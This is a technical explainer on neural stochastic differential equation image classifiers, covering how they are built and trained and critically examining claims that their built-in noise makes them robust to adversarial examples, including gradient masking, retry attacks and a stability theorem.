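# Neural stochastic differential equation classifiers and the robustness claimed for their noise

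## What neural SDE classifiers are and what was claimed for them

A neural stochastic differential equation (SDE) classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, usually images, into classes. It replaces much of the stack of separate layers used in most deep networks with one equation for how the network's internal state changes continuously with depth. The equation includes a random noise term, which usually stays on after training, so the same image can give slightly different outputs on two runs.

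Researchers introduced the design in 2019. They wanted the noise to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit its training data at the expense of new data. They also argued that the noise protects against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. The second claim is contested. An attack can fail because the classifier has become hard to fool or because the noise has disrupted the attacker's calculations, and a table of accuracies doesn't show which happened.

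### Adversarial examples and the attacker

An image $x'$ is an adversarial example for an image $x$ if the distance between the two is small and the classifier assigns $x'$ to a class other than the true class of $x$. This is the usual definition, given in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). There are two common ways to measure the distance. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. The $\ell_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

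CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, making 3,072 numbers, which researchers rescale from whole numbers between 0 and 255 to the range 0 to 1. The customary $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, so an attacker may shift every value by up to 8 of the original levels, which a person will barely notice. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) used this limit, and *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) still uses it. Shifting every value by the full 8/255 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, whereas the $\ell_2$ limit in *DIGN* is 0.5. The two limits allow different attacks, so resistance under one does not guarantee resistance under the other.

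To find a harmful change within the limit, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the benchmark attack. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on input $x$ with true label $y$. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss. PGD leaves $\theta$ alone and changes $x$ to raise it:

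$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the magnitude, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the size limit. The attacker repeats this step seven times in Rakin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests and twenty times, with $\alpha = 2/255$, in one of Ye and colleagues' tests. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. It depends on the attack, and a weak attack leaves it high, so a reported figure is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst change the limit allows.

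To test how close PGD comes to finding the worst-case perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But they used deterministic networks, which have one gradient at each point, so the experiment doesn't cover noisy networks, whose gradient at the same point changes every time the attacker computes it.

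In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. For a randomised network, Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the draw used at prediction. Ye and colleagues (2026) adopt the same rule, so the attacker must commit to one altered image before the noise is drawn. This seems a fair setting for neural SDEs. It also lets the attacker run a private copy of the network as often as the budget permits.

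Defenders choose between two ways of training. Natural training minimises the average loss on unmodified data. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta, x, y)] \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and trains on the results. This works, but it is slow and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unmodified images, so a defence that needed only a little noise would be attractive.

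### From layers to a noisy differential equation

The layers that a neural SDE replaces are those of a residual network, where each block adds a correction to the state it receives:

$$h_{n+1} = h_n + f(h_n; w_n)$$

Here $h_n$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network carries from block to block, and $w_n$ are the weights of block $n$. Each residual block is one step of Euler's method, which follows the equation $dh/dt = f(h,t)$ by taking short straight steps, $h(t+\Delta t) = h(t) + \Delta t\, f(h(t),t)$. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, make the match exact by giving each of $L$ blocks a slice $\Delta t = 1/L$ of the depth and dividing the block's correction by $\Delta t$.

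In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) took the limit of more layers and smaller steps. In their neural ODE, a single network $f$ takes the hidden state and the depth $t$ and outputs the hidden state's rate of change. A numerical solver starts from the input $h(0)$ and computes the end state $h(T)$, which the classifier uses to predict the class. A neural ODE is deterministic, so the same $h(0)$ always leads to the same $h(T)$.

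A neural SDE adds one term:

$$dh = f(h,t)\,dt + G(h,t)\,dB$$

The function $f$ is the drift. $G$ is the diffusion, which sets how strongly noise enters and may depend on the hidden state. $B$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path, and its increments are the easiest way to understand it. Over a stretch of depth $\Delta t$ the path moves by a Gaussian random amount with mean zero and variance $\Delta t$, and its movements over separate stretches are independent. A solver can therefore take a noisy Euler step,

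$$h(t+\Delta t) \approx h(t) + f(h,t)\,\Delta t + G(h,t)\sqrt{\Delta t}\; z,$$

with a fresh standard Gaussian draw $z$ each time. With $\Delta t = 0.1$, the step size in the image classifiers of *Continuum Dropout for Neural Differential Equations* (2025), each increment of $B$ has a standard deviation of about 0.32, and ten of them together have a variance of 1. Cutting the same depth into a hundred steps gives smaller increments and the same total variance. This is why noise scales with $\sqrt{\Delta t}$ and drift with $\Delta t$: independent shocks partly cancel, while drift in a steady direction accumulates. One complete draw of the noise, from depth 0 to depth $T$, is a Brownian path. Once the path is fixed, the network is as deterministic as a neural ODE.

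### The claim

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) made the case for robustness in *Neural SDE*. They argued that a small change to the input of a neural ODE grows with depth, and that suitable noise stops this growth.

In *How Does Noise Help Robustness?*, published at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) use the one-dimensional equation $dx = x\,dt$ to illustrate how a small input change can grow. Its solutions are multiples of $e^t$, so two starting points a distance $\delta$ apart are $\delta e^t$ apart at time $t$. The gap is 2.7 times its original size at $t=1$ and about 22,000 times at $t=10$. The bluntest wording, that a small input change "could eventually blow up", appears in Google Research's listing of the paper, under the names of Hsieh, Xiao and Liu (2020), *How Does Noise Help Robustness?*, but not in the proceedings abstract.

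The milder wording is easier to defend, because some ODEs, such as $dx = -x\,dt$, shrink the gap between two starting points. If $f$ never changes by more than $K$ times the change in $h$, an initial gap can grow by a factor of at most $e^{KT}$ over depth $T$, but a trained network may stay far below this bound. The relevant quantity is the growth around a given image over the network's actual depth. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) treats the largest such growth rate as a local indicator of adversarial vulnerability. The use of an ODE does not by itself imply the amplification that Liu and colleagues describe, so it has to be measured in each trained network.

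For the other half of the claim, they used a theorem from the stability theory of SDEs that gives conditions under which a perturbation dies out along almost every random path as time goes to infinity. They presented this as an account of noisy networks in general, including ones with ordinary layers, where earlier work had already reported gains. The SDE in their classifier starts from the output of a convolutional block rather than from the pixels, which affects how far the account applies. An attacker's 8/255 perturbation passes through this block, which is outside the equation, before depth 0, and the block may enlarge it.

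Two of the same researchers had already proposed a method of this kind, random self-ensemble, in 2017. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, put a Gaussian noise layer before every convolution, in both training and prediction, and averaged the outputs of several runs. Part of the appeal was speed, since they estimated that PGD adversarial training took about ten times as long. Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each residual block and averaged several networks, but also trained them adversarially. Rakin and colleagues made the noise level trainable and found that under natural training, which minimises only the ordinary loss, the noise coefficients shrank from 0.25 to below 0.01 in every layer. Only adversarial training kept some of them large. Researchers have continued to propose noise-based methods, including two from 2026.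 Ye and colleagues add noise to the input, while Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, shape the noise in a hidden layer to match the displacements that attacks cause there.

### What "noise helps" can mean

People who say that noise makes a classifier robust may have any of three effects in mind, and the literature often runs them together.

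One way noise could make a classifier more robust is by smoothing the function it learns. Averaging the output over all Brownian paths gives the mean classifier, which is a deterministic function of the image. If noise has made that function change slowly around an image, there may be no adversarial example within the size limit. Wang and colleagues argue that a residual network without noise can be a highly irregular function of its input, and that diffusion smooths it. The 2017 paper argues similarly that noise during training acts like a penalty on the network's sensitivity, but its derivation treats the loss as convex, and the loss of a deep network generally isn't.

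Noise can also make the attacker's gradient unreliable. At each step, PGD on a noisy network follows the gradient for one Brownian path, and the gradient for the next path may point elsewhere. The 2017 paper gives this as a purpose of noise at prediction, "to perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks". Athalye and colleagues classify it as a form of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference, found that seven relied on some form of masking, and broke six of those completely and one partially. An attacker can counter random gradients by averaging over many noise draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a randomised defence, reports that robust accuracy fell at every attack size as the attacker averaged more samples.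 Noise of this sort increases the computation an attack needs. Ye and colleagues accept this and aim to make the increase large, with a network whose gradients under different noise draws are nearly at right angles to each other.

The prediction itself is also random. An attacker prepares an image against past draws of the noise, but the network classifies it with a new draw, so the attack may fail by chance. Ye and colleagues explicitly aim for a low probability of error over the noise, which does not require a correct prediction on every draw. If an altered image fools the network on 10% of draws and the attacker can submit it repeatedly, the chance of at least one success after $n$ tries is $1 - 0.9^{n}$, which is 65% after ten tries and 90% after twenty-two. Resubmitting the same image to a deterministic classifier gains nothing. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and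 Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can directly increase vulnerability to an attacker who makes repeated attempts, and recommends avoiding it where possible.

Of these effects, only the smoother function protects against an attacker who averages gradients over enough noise samples and can retry. Averaging removes the noise from the gradient, and retrying gives the attacker more chances at a noise draw on which the attack succeeds. The smoother function protects only if the defender averages predictions over enough paths, because a single noisy run can still misclassify an image that the mean classifier gets right.

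An experiment in the 2019 paper shows how hard the effects are to tell apart. Liu and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 image, made an adversarial version with what they call a regular PGD attack, ran both images through the network and plotted the gap between the hidden states against depth. With noise, the gap grew much more slowly than in a neural ODE. Either a smoother function or a PGD attack that had followed erratic gradients and settled on a less harmful image would produce that plot. Repeating the attack with gradients averaged over many Brownian paths would help distinguish the two explanations.

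## How the noisy layers compute a prediction and are trained

Liu and colleagues' classifier has four parts. A single convolutional block turns the image into the starting state $h(0)$. The SDE block, the only noisy part, carries $h(0)$ to $h(T)$ without changing the number of hidden units. Average pooling shrinks the result, and a linear classifier turns it into one score per class. The SDE block, whose drift $f$ is a stack of convolutional layers, contains most of the trainable weights. On CIFAR-10 the whole network has about 115,000 weights, which is small for an image classifier.

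### One noisy forward pass

Inside the SDE block, a solver repeats the noisy Euler step from the previous section, known as the Euler–Maruyama method. Writing $h_k$ for the state after $k$ steps, take a toy block with one hidden unit, drift $f = wh$ with a single weight $w = 1$, constant diffusion $G = 0.5$, step size $\Delta t = 0.1$ and starting state $h_0 = 1$. Each step adds a tenth of the current state, plus $0.5\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.158$ times the random draw. If the first three draws are 0.8, −0.5 and 1.1, then

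$$h_1 = 1 + 0.1 + 0.126 = 1.226$$
$$h_2 = 1.226 + 0.123 - 0.079 = 1.270$$
$$h_3 = 1.270 + 0.127 + 0.174 = 1.571$$

Without noise the unit would have ended at $1.1^3 = 1.331$. Another path, with draws −1.0, 0.3 and −0.6, ends at 1.097. The standard deviation of a single run is about 0.30 here, and averaging ten independent runs reduces it to about 0.10.

The average over all paths is exactly 1.331 in this example only because the drift is linear and the noise is additive. With a non-linear drift, the average output generally differs from the output of the same network with its noise switched off. An experimenter therefore has to estimate the mean classifier by running the noisy network many times.

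To make a prediction, Liu and colleagues leave the noise on, run the image through the network several times and average the outputs. Ordinary dropout, which disables randomly chosen units, is random only during training. At prediction, the network scales its units down by a fixed factor to approximate the average over all the networks that dropout could produce, as Sun, Tao and Du (2018) describe in *Stochastic Training of Residual Networks*.

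On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, the network with dropout-style noise reached 83.60% accuracy with its noise switched off and 84.55% with averaging, against 81.63% for the neural ODE. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, averaging instead lowered the accuracy of the network with multiplicative noise from 46.94% to 46.65%. The advantage over the neural ODE may also be partly due to how the networks were trained. Oganesyan, Volokhova and Vetrov (2020), in *Stochasticity in Neural ODEs*, found that the advantage became negligible when they trained both kinds of network with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images to the training set.

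Each extra path requires another full run of the solver. *Continuum Dropout for Neural Differential Equations*, which also averages over random runs, reports stable performance with as few as five. But stable accuracy over a whole test set is easier to get than a precise output for one image. If an attacker has pushed an image close to the boundary between two classes, the average of five runs may easily fall on the wrong side.

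### The forms of noise

Liu and colleagues tested three choices of $G$. All are diagonal matrices, so each hidden unit receives its own independent noise:

$$\text{additive: } G = \sigma_t I \qquad \text{multiplicative: } G = \sigma_t\,\mathrm{diag}(h) \qquad \text{dropout-style: } G = \sigma_t\,\mathrm{diag}(f(h,t))$$

For a unit with state $h = 2$ and drift $f = 0.3$, with $\sigma_t = 0.5$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, the noise in one step has a standard deviation of 0.158 if additive, 0.316 if multiplicative and 0.047 if dropout-style. Multiplicative noise is zero when the unit's state is zero, and dropout-style noise is zero when its drift is zero.

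Liu and colleagues searched for a suitable $\sigma_t$ for each form of noise. Even with $\sigma_t$ fixed, training can make additive noise smaller relative to the hidden states by enlarging those states and shrinking the final classifier's weights to compensate.

### Why dropout has no noisy limit

Their dropout-style equation starts from a residual network in which dropout multiplies each unit's correction by $\gamma/p$. Here $\gamma$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and dividing by $p$ keeps the average correction unchanged. Separating the average from the fluctuation gives

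$$h_{n+1} = h_n + f(h_n) + f(h_n)\odot\Big(\frac{\gamma_n}{p} - 1\Big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit. The bracket has mean zero. Since $\gamma$ has variance $p(1-p)$, the bracket has variance $p(1-p)/p^2 = (1-p)/p$. Liu and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, and write the continuous version as

$$dh = f(h,t)\,dt + \sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}}\;f(h,t)\odot dB .$$

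The Gaussian substitute has the same mean and variance as dropout noise but a different distribution. With $p = 0.5$, dropout either doubles a correction or deletes it. The Gaussian noise falls below −1 about 16% of the time and then reverses the correction, which dropout never does.

The step size causes a more serious problem. When a residual network takes steps of size $\Delta t$, its correction is $f\,\Delta t$, and dropout multiplies that whole quantity. The two versions then add different amounts of variance per step:

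$$\text{dropout: } \tfrac{1-p}{p}\,f^2\,\Delta t^2 \qquad\qquad \text{SDE: } \tfrac{1-p}{p}\,f^2\,\Delta t$$

If $f$ stays roughly constant over the $T/\Delta t$ steps, dropout contributes a total variance of $\tfrac{1-p}{p} f^2\, T\,\Delta t$, which goes to zero as the steps get finer. The SDE contributes $\tfrac{1-p}{p} f^2\, T$ at any step size. With $f = T = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, dropout gives a total variance of 0.1 over ten steps and 0.01 over a hundred, while the SDE gives 1 both times. The two agree at $\Delta t = 1$, which is the original residual network. Putting $\sqrt{\Delta t\,(1-p)/p}$ in the equation instead makes them agree at another step size, but the equation then has to change whenever the step size does.

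Álvarez-López and Hernández (2025), in *Convergence, design and training of continuous-time dropout as a random batch method*, prove for a broad class of neural ODEs that dropout noise vanishes as the active neurons are redrawn more often. They redraw the set after every interval of length $s$ and rescale the active neurons so that the average drift matches that of the full network. The mean squared distance between the random trajectory and the noise-free one is then at most a constant times $s$, at every depth, so cutting $s$ to a quarter halves the bound on the root-mean-square distance. This result suits their aim, which is to approximate a deterministic network with less computation by running only part of it at a time, but it is a problem for a defender who wants dropout to supply noise.

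A similar thing happens as ordinary residual networks become very large. According to *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (2026), the variance that dropout causes in both the forward and the backward pass vanishes in the limit. Dropout still affects training there, through random masking of the weight updates. (This masking is a training rule and has nothing to do with the gradient masking that misleads attackers.)

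The dropout-style SDE is a valid noisy network, but stability results about it don't apply to a deep network with ordinary dropout and small residual steps. Additive noise has the opposite problem. Adding noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$ after each of $N$ layers gives a total variance of $N\sigma^2$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases, so the variance per layer has to shrink to keep the total bounded.

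*Continuum Dropout*, which calls the 2019 construction an unfaithful analogue of dropout, keeps the randomness by tying it to depth instead of to solver steps. Each hidden unit alternates between moving and pausing, and the periods have random, exponentially distributed lengths. If the units stop moving at rate $\lambda_1$ and start again at rate $\lambda_2$, the share of them paused at the end is

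$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}\Big(1 - e^{-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)T}\Big).$$

With $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 4$ and $T = 1$, that is about 20%. A finer solver reproduces the same pauses more accurately and does not average them out.

### Gradients along a fixed path

Training requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, but the noise makes the loss vary from run to run. The standard method is the pathwise gradient, which is computed by drawing a Brownian path, holding it fixed and differentiating the network as if it were deterministic. Under mild conditions, the average of these gradients over paths equals the gradient of the average loss, so training can use one path per image and average out the randomness over many updates. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the image in the same way.

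In the toy block, let $\beta_k$ be the derivative of $h_k$ with respect to the weight $w$. Differentiating the Euler–Maruyama step gives $\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k + (h_k + w\beta_k)\,\Delta t$, starting from $\beta_0 = 0$. Along the first path, $\beta$ goes from 0 to 0.100, 0.233 and 0.383. Along the second, it ends at 0.333. Both paths have the same weight and starting state, but their gradients differ because they pass through different values of $h_k$.

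Liu and colleagues compute gradients in this forward direction. For a full network the sensitivity $\beta = \partial h/\partial w$ follows a second SDE driven by the same Brownian path:

$$d\beta = \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\beta\Big)dt + \Big(\frac{\partial G}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial G}{\partial h}\beta\Big)dB .$$

The solver advances $h$ and $\beta$ together and can discard each state once it has computed the next one. This is the basis for the claim that memory use stays constant, whereas ordinary backpropagation needs memory in proportion to the number of steps.

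The claim is true only in the sense that memory does not grow with the number of steps. $\beta$ has one entry for every pair of a hidden unit and a weight. Suppose the block has 4,096 hidden units, an illustrative figure equal to 64 channels of 8 × 8 values. With 115,000 weights, $\beta$ then has about 471 million entries, or 1.9 gigabytes per image at four bytes each. By comparison, storing the hidden state at each of ten steps takes 40,960 numbers. Backpropagation also has to store values from inside the drift network, but even if each step needed twenty times as much storage, the total would stay below a million numbers. Handling one weight at a time would avoid storing the full matrix but would take 115,000 separate passes.

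Li, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations*, make the same objection to the explicit matrix. They compare how the costs grow, where $N$ is the number of solver steps and $D$ the number of states and parameters:

| Method | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward sensitivity | constant in $N$ | $N \times D$ |
| Backpropagation through the solver | $N$ | $N$ |
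| Stochastic adjoint | constant in $N$ | $N \log N$ |

Backpropagation through the solver saves the states during the forward pass and then works backward from the loss. It carries only a vector $a_k$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $h_k$, which has one entry per hidden unit. In the toy block, with $h_3$ as the loss, $a_3 = 1$, $a_2 = 1.1$ and $a_1 = 1.21$. Each step contributes $a_{k+1}h_k\,\Delta t$ to the weight gradient, and these contributions sum to $0.121 + 0.135 + 0.127 = 0.383$, the same answer as before. This is the simplest method and is usually practical for a classifier with ten or twenty steps.

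### Retracing a path from a seed

The stochastic adjoint method of Li and colleagues also carries the vector $a$ backwards, but does not save the states. It starts from $h(T)$ and solves the SDE in reverse, recovering $h$ and accumulating the gradient.

Euler–Maruyama evaluates $G$ at the start of each step. When the SDE is solved in reverse, the start is the opposite end of the step, so changing the signs leads back to the wrong state if $G$ depends on $h$. Li and colleagues first convert the equation to its Stratonovich form, which averages $G$ over the two ends of a step and so treats both directions alike.

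The reverse pass must also use exactly the same noise as the forward pass. A fixed-step solver could save its random draws, but an adaptive solver may evaluate the path at different depths on the way back. Li and colleagues instead recompute any point of the path from one random seed, using a method they call a virtual Brownian tree. Suppose the seed gives $B(0) = 0$ and $B(1) = 0.6$. Given those two values, the midpoint $B(0.5)$ is Gaussian with mean 0.3 and variance 0.25, and a second seed, computed from the first by a fixed rule, determines its value. To find $B(0.3)$, the algorithm moves to the left half, draws $B(0.25)$ in the same way, moves to the interval from 0.25 to 0.5, and keeps halving until it is close enough to 0.3. The same depth always leads to the same seeds and the same value, so only the first seed needs to be stored.

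The adjoint method's weakness is that its gradients can be inaccurate. The reverse solver makes its own numerical errors, so the states it recovers differ slightly from those of the forward pass, and these differences cause errors in the gradient. Kidger, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Accurate Gradients for Neural SDEs*, measured very large errors with standard solvers on a small test network, although smaller steps reduced them. An attack that relied on such gradients could fail because of these numerical errors alone.

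They removed the error with a solver called reversible Heun, which keeps an auxiliary copy of the state so that each step can be computed exactly from the next. Its gradients match those of backpropagation through the solver to within rounding error. They also replaced the virtual Brownian tree with the Brownian Interval, which stores seeds for the intervals the solver uses and caches recent results. It was up to 10.6 times faster in their tests and became the default in torchsde, a widely used library for neural SDEs.

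### Noise on the weights

Another family of networks puts the SDE on the weights and leaves the hidden state without noise of its own. In *Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks with Stochastic Differential Equations* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the weights $w_t$ change with depth along a random path, and the hidden state responds to them:

$$dw_t = f_w(w_t,t)\,dt + g(w_t,t)\,dB, \qquad dh_t = f_h(h_t,t,w_t)\,dt .$$

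Each Brownian path determines a complete set of weights, and therefore one deterministic continuous-depth network. Averaging over paths averages the predictions of many such networks. The spread of the weights is meant to represent Bayesian uncertainty about their values given the data.

This changes the training objective. If a trainer simply fits drift and diffusion to the data, the diffusion tends towards zero, as both Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues point out. The shrinking noise coefficients that Rakin and colleagues saw under natural training are a similar effect. Xu and colleagues start from a prior, a random process that describes the weights before any data, with drift $-w$ and constant diffusion $\sigma$. They then learn a new drift for the weights by maximising

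$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p(\text{data}\mid w) - \tfrac12\int_0^1 \|u_t\|^2\,dt\Big],$$

where $u_t$ is the gap between the prior's drift and the learned drift, divided by the diffusion. The learned process must have the same diffusion as the prior, because otherwise the penalty is infinite. Training therefore cannot switch the noise off, though it can learn a hidden-state response that depends little on it. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 89.84% accuracy, against 88.30% for a comparable neural ODE.

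Making every weight random at every depth takes a lot of computation, and Calvo-Ordoñez, Meunier and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Stochastic Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that it is unnecessary. One of their designs adds noise over only part of the depth. The weights stay random after that part unless the designer resets them to a fixed or learned value. Another design makes only some of the weights random, but does so at every depth. The equation for the other weights must then exclude the random ones, since any weight that depends on a random weight becomes random too. They report better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than fully random versions, with less computation.

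### Solvers and stable designs in recent work

Recent image classifiers mostly use fixed steps. Xu and colleagues tried adaptive solvers but found that estimating the error added substantial overhead, so they trained their final models with fixed steps. They also found that backpropagation and the adjoint method gave similar accuracy in similar time, so the adjoint method's advantage was its lower memory use.

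In *Modeling Neural Networks with Privacy Using Neural Stochastic Differential Equations*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a stochastic version of the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the drift several times per step. Their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers have three SDE blocks instead of one, with increasing numbers of filters. They also replace the last few layers of a trained residual network with an SDE block and fine-tune the result, which avoids training from scratch. They aim to stop outsiders from working out which images were in the training set, so their choice of solver is weak evidence about which solver suits adversarial robustness.

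A more elaborate solver helps less here than in a neural ODE. Li and colleagues explain that, for a general diffusion matrix, making the error fall faster than $\sqrt{\Delta t}$ requires random integrals that take a lot of computation to simulate. Diagonal noise, as in the 2019 classifier, allows methods whose error falls in proportion to $\Delta t$. But a classifier trained with ten coarse steps is, in practice, a ten-layer noisy residual network, so anyone testing it should attack that network rather than a more accurate solution of the underlying equation.

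The choice of $G$ probably matters more than the solver. Oh, Lim and Kim (2024), in *Stable Neural Stochastic Differential Equations in Analyzing Irregular Time Series Data*, compared six diffusion functions on a motion-sensor task with half the data missing. Training was unstable when $G$ was the cube of the state's size, and also when it was an unrestricted neural network, the most obvious choice. They recommend three restricted forms:

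$$dh = f(h)\,dt + \sigma(t)\,dB, \qquad dh = f(h,t)\,dt + \sigma(t)\,h\,dB, \qquad \frac{dh}{h} = f(h,t)\,dt + \sigma(t)\,dB .$$

The first has additive noise, the second has multiplicative noise, and the third has multiplicative noise with a drift that also scales with the state. In the third, a unit that starts positive never becomes negative, and a unit at zero stays there, much like a switched-off unit in an ordinary network. Oh and colleagues prove that small changes in the input data have a limited effect on the distribution of the output. Their theorems assume, among other things, that the drift pulls large states back towards the origin. For multiplicative noise, they also require $\sigma^2$ to exceed twice the drift's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the drift can magnify a difference between two states.

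## The stability theorem and what it leaves unprotected

The stability theorem behind the robustness claim comes from Xuerong Mao's textbook on SDEs. Liu and colleagues apply it to two slightly different starting states that receive the same noise. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees much less robustness for a classifier than they suggest.

### Two inputs on one path

Let $h$ be the hidden state for a clean image, $\tilde h$ the state for an altered one, and $\eta = \tilde h - h$ the gap between them. Both states follow the neural SDE with drift $f$ and diffusion $G$. If they also share a Brownian path, subtracting one equation from the other gives

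$$d\eta = f_\Delta\,dt + G_\Delta\,dB, \qquad f_\Delta = f(h+\eta,t)-f(h,t), \quad G_\Delta = G(h+\eta,t)-G(h,t).$$

The subtraction works only if both runs share the same noise path, an assumption that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If the paths differed, the noise terms would not combine, and even two runs of the same image would diverge. On a shared path, a gap of zero stays zero, so stability depends on whether a small non-zero gap shrinks or grows.

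The gap's zero solution is almost surely exponentially stable if

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\ \frac1t\log\|\eta_t\| < 0 \quad\text{with probability one, for every } \eta_0.$$

The left-hand side is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of the gap. An exponent of −0.5 means that the gap eventually shrinks roughly like $e^{-0.5t}$, but the definition puts no limit on how long this takes to begin. Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the same shared-path argument for networks that read sequences, and state that the exponential bound holds only after a random time that differs from path to path.

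### Mao's conditions and the corollary

To prove stability, one looks for a Lyapunov function $V(\eta,t)$, a non-negative measure of the gap's size. Mao's theorem asks for constants $p>0$, $c_1>0$, $c_2$ and $c_3\ge 0$ such that, for every non-zero gap,

$$c_1\|\eta\|^p \le V, \qquad \mathcal{L}V \le c_2 V, \qquad \|V_\eta\, G_\Delta\|^2 \ge c_3 V^2 .$$

Here $V_\eta$ is the gradient of $V$ with respect to the gap, and $\mathcal{L}V$ is the average rate at which $V$ changes:

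$$\mathcal{L}V = V_t + V_\eta f_\Delta + \tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big[G_\Delta^\top V_{\eta\eta} G_\Delta\big].$$

The second condition limits how fast $V$ can grow on average. The third is a demand for noise: whenever there is a gap, the noise must shake $V$ by at least a fixed proportion of its size. The conclusion is

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\log\|\eta_t\| \le -\frac{c_3-2c_2}{2p} \quad\text{with probability one.}$$

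It may look odd that more shaking helps. The reason is that the proof follows $\log V$ instead of $V$. Itô's formula, the chain rule for SDEs, gives

$$d\log V = \Big(\frac{\mathcal{L}V}{V} - \frac{\|V_\eta G_\Delta\|^2}{2V^2}\Big)dt + \text{noise with mean zero},$$

and the subtracted term is at least $c_3/2$. A small example shows where it comes from. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to rise by half or fall by half at each step. Its average never changes, but one rise and one fall multiply it by $1.5\times0.5 = 0.75$. Proportional shocks therefore push the typical value down while leaving the average alone. The rest of the proof shows that the mean-zero noise accumulates too slowly to cancel this downward push.

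The 2019 paper gives $c_3\ge 2c_2$ as a sufficient condition for stability. The inequality has to be strict, because equality guarantees only that the exponent is at most zero.

For the corollary, Liu and colleagues take $G=\sigma h$ with a single scalar Brownian motion, so that one random factor scales the whole hidden state. Then $G_\Delta=\sigma\eta$. Let $L$ be the drift's Lipschitz constant, so that $\|f_\Delta\|\le L\|\eta\|$, and choose $V=\|\eta\|^2$, which makes $p=2$. The two conditions become

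$$\mathcal{L}V \le (2L+\sigma^2)V, \qquad \|V_\eta G_\Delta\|^2 = 4\sigma^2V^2,$$

so $c_2=2L+\sigma^2$ and $c_3=4\sigma^2$. The exponent is then at most $L-\sigma^2/2$, and every gap dies out if $\sigma^2>2L$.

The mathematics is established. Oh and colleagues remark that the 2019 paper "merely reiterates" well-known stability results. The paper's new step was to use those results to explain adversarial robustness, and that step needs checking.

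### The toy equation

Liu and colleagues introduce the idea with $dx = x\,dt+\sigma x\,dB$, a noisy version of the growth equation from the first section. The preprint gives the solution as $x_0\exp\big((1-\sigma^2)t+\sigma B_t\big)$ and puts the threshold for decay at $\sigma>1$. Itô's formula gives a different exponent:

$$x_t = x_0\exp\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\big)t+\sigma B_t\Big).$$

Stability therefore requires $\sigma>\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which agrees with the paper's corollary at $L=1$. At $\sigma=1.2$ the printed exponent is −0.44, which would mean decay, but the correct one is +0.28. At exactly $\sigma=\sqrt2$ the solution is $x_0e^{\sqrt2B_t}$, which swings between very small and very large values forever, so the inequality in the theorem has to be strict.

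The slip doesn't affect the preprint's simulation, which uses $\sigma=2.8$, far above either threshold. Because the equation is linear, the gap between two solutions obeys the same equation as $x$ itself. The following figures for its growth by $t=1$ are direct calculations from the corrected solution and do not appear in the paper:

| Growth of the gap at $t=1$, $\sigma=2.8$ | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
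| Median | $e^{1-\sigma^2/2}$ | 0.054 |
| Mean | $e^{1}$ | 2.72 |
| Root mean square | $e^{1+\sigma^2/2}$ | 137 |

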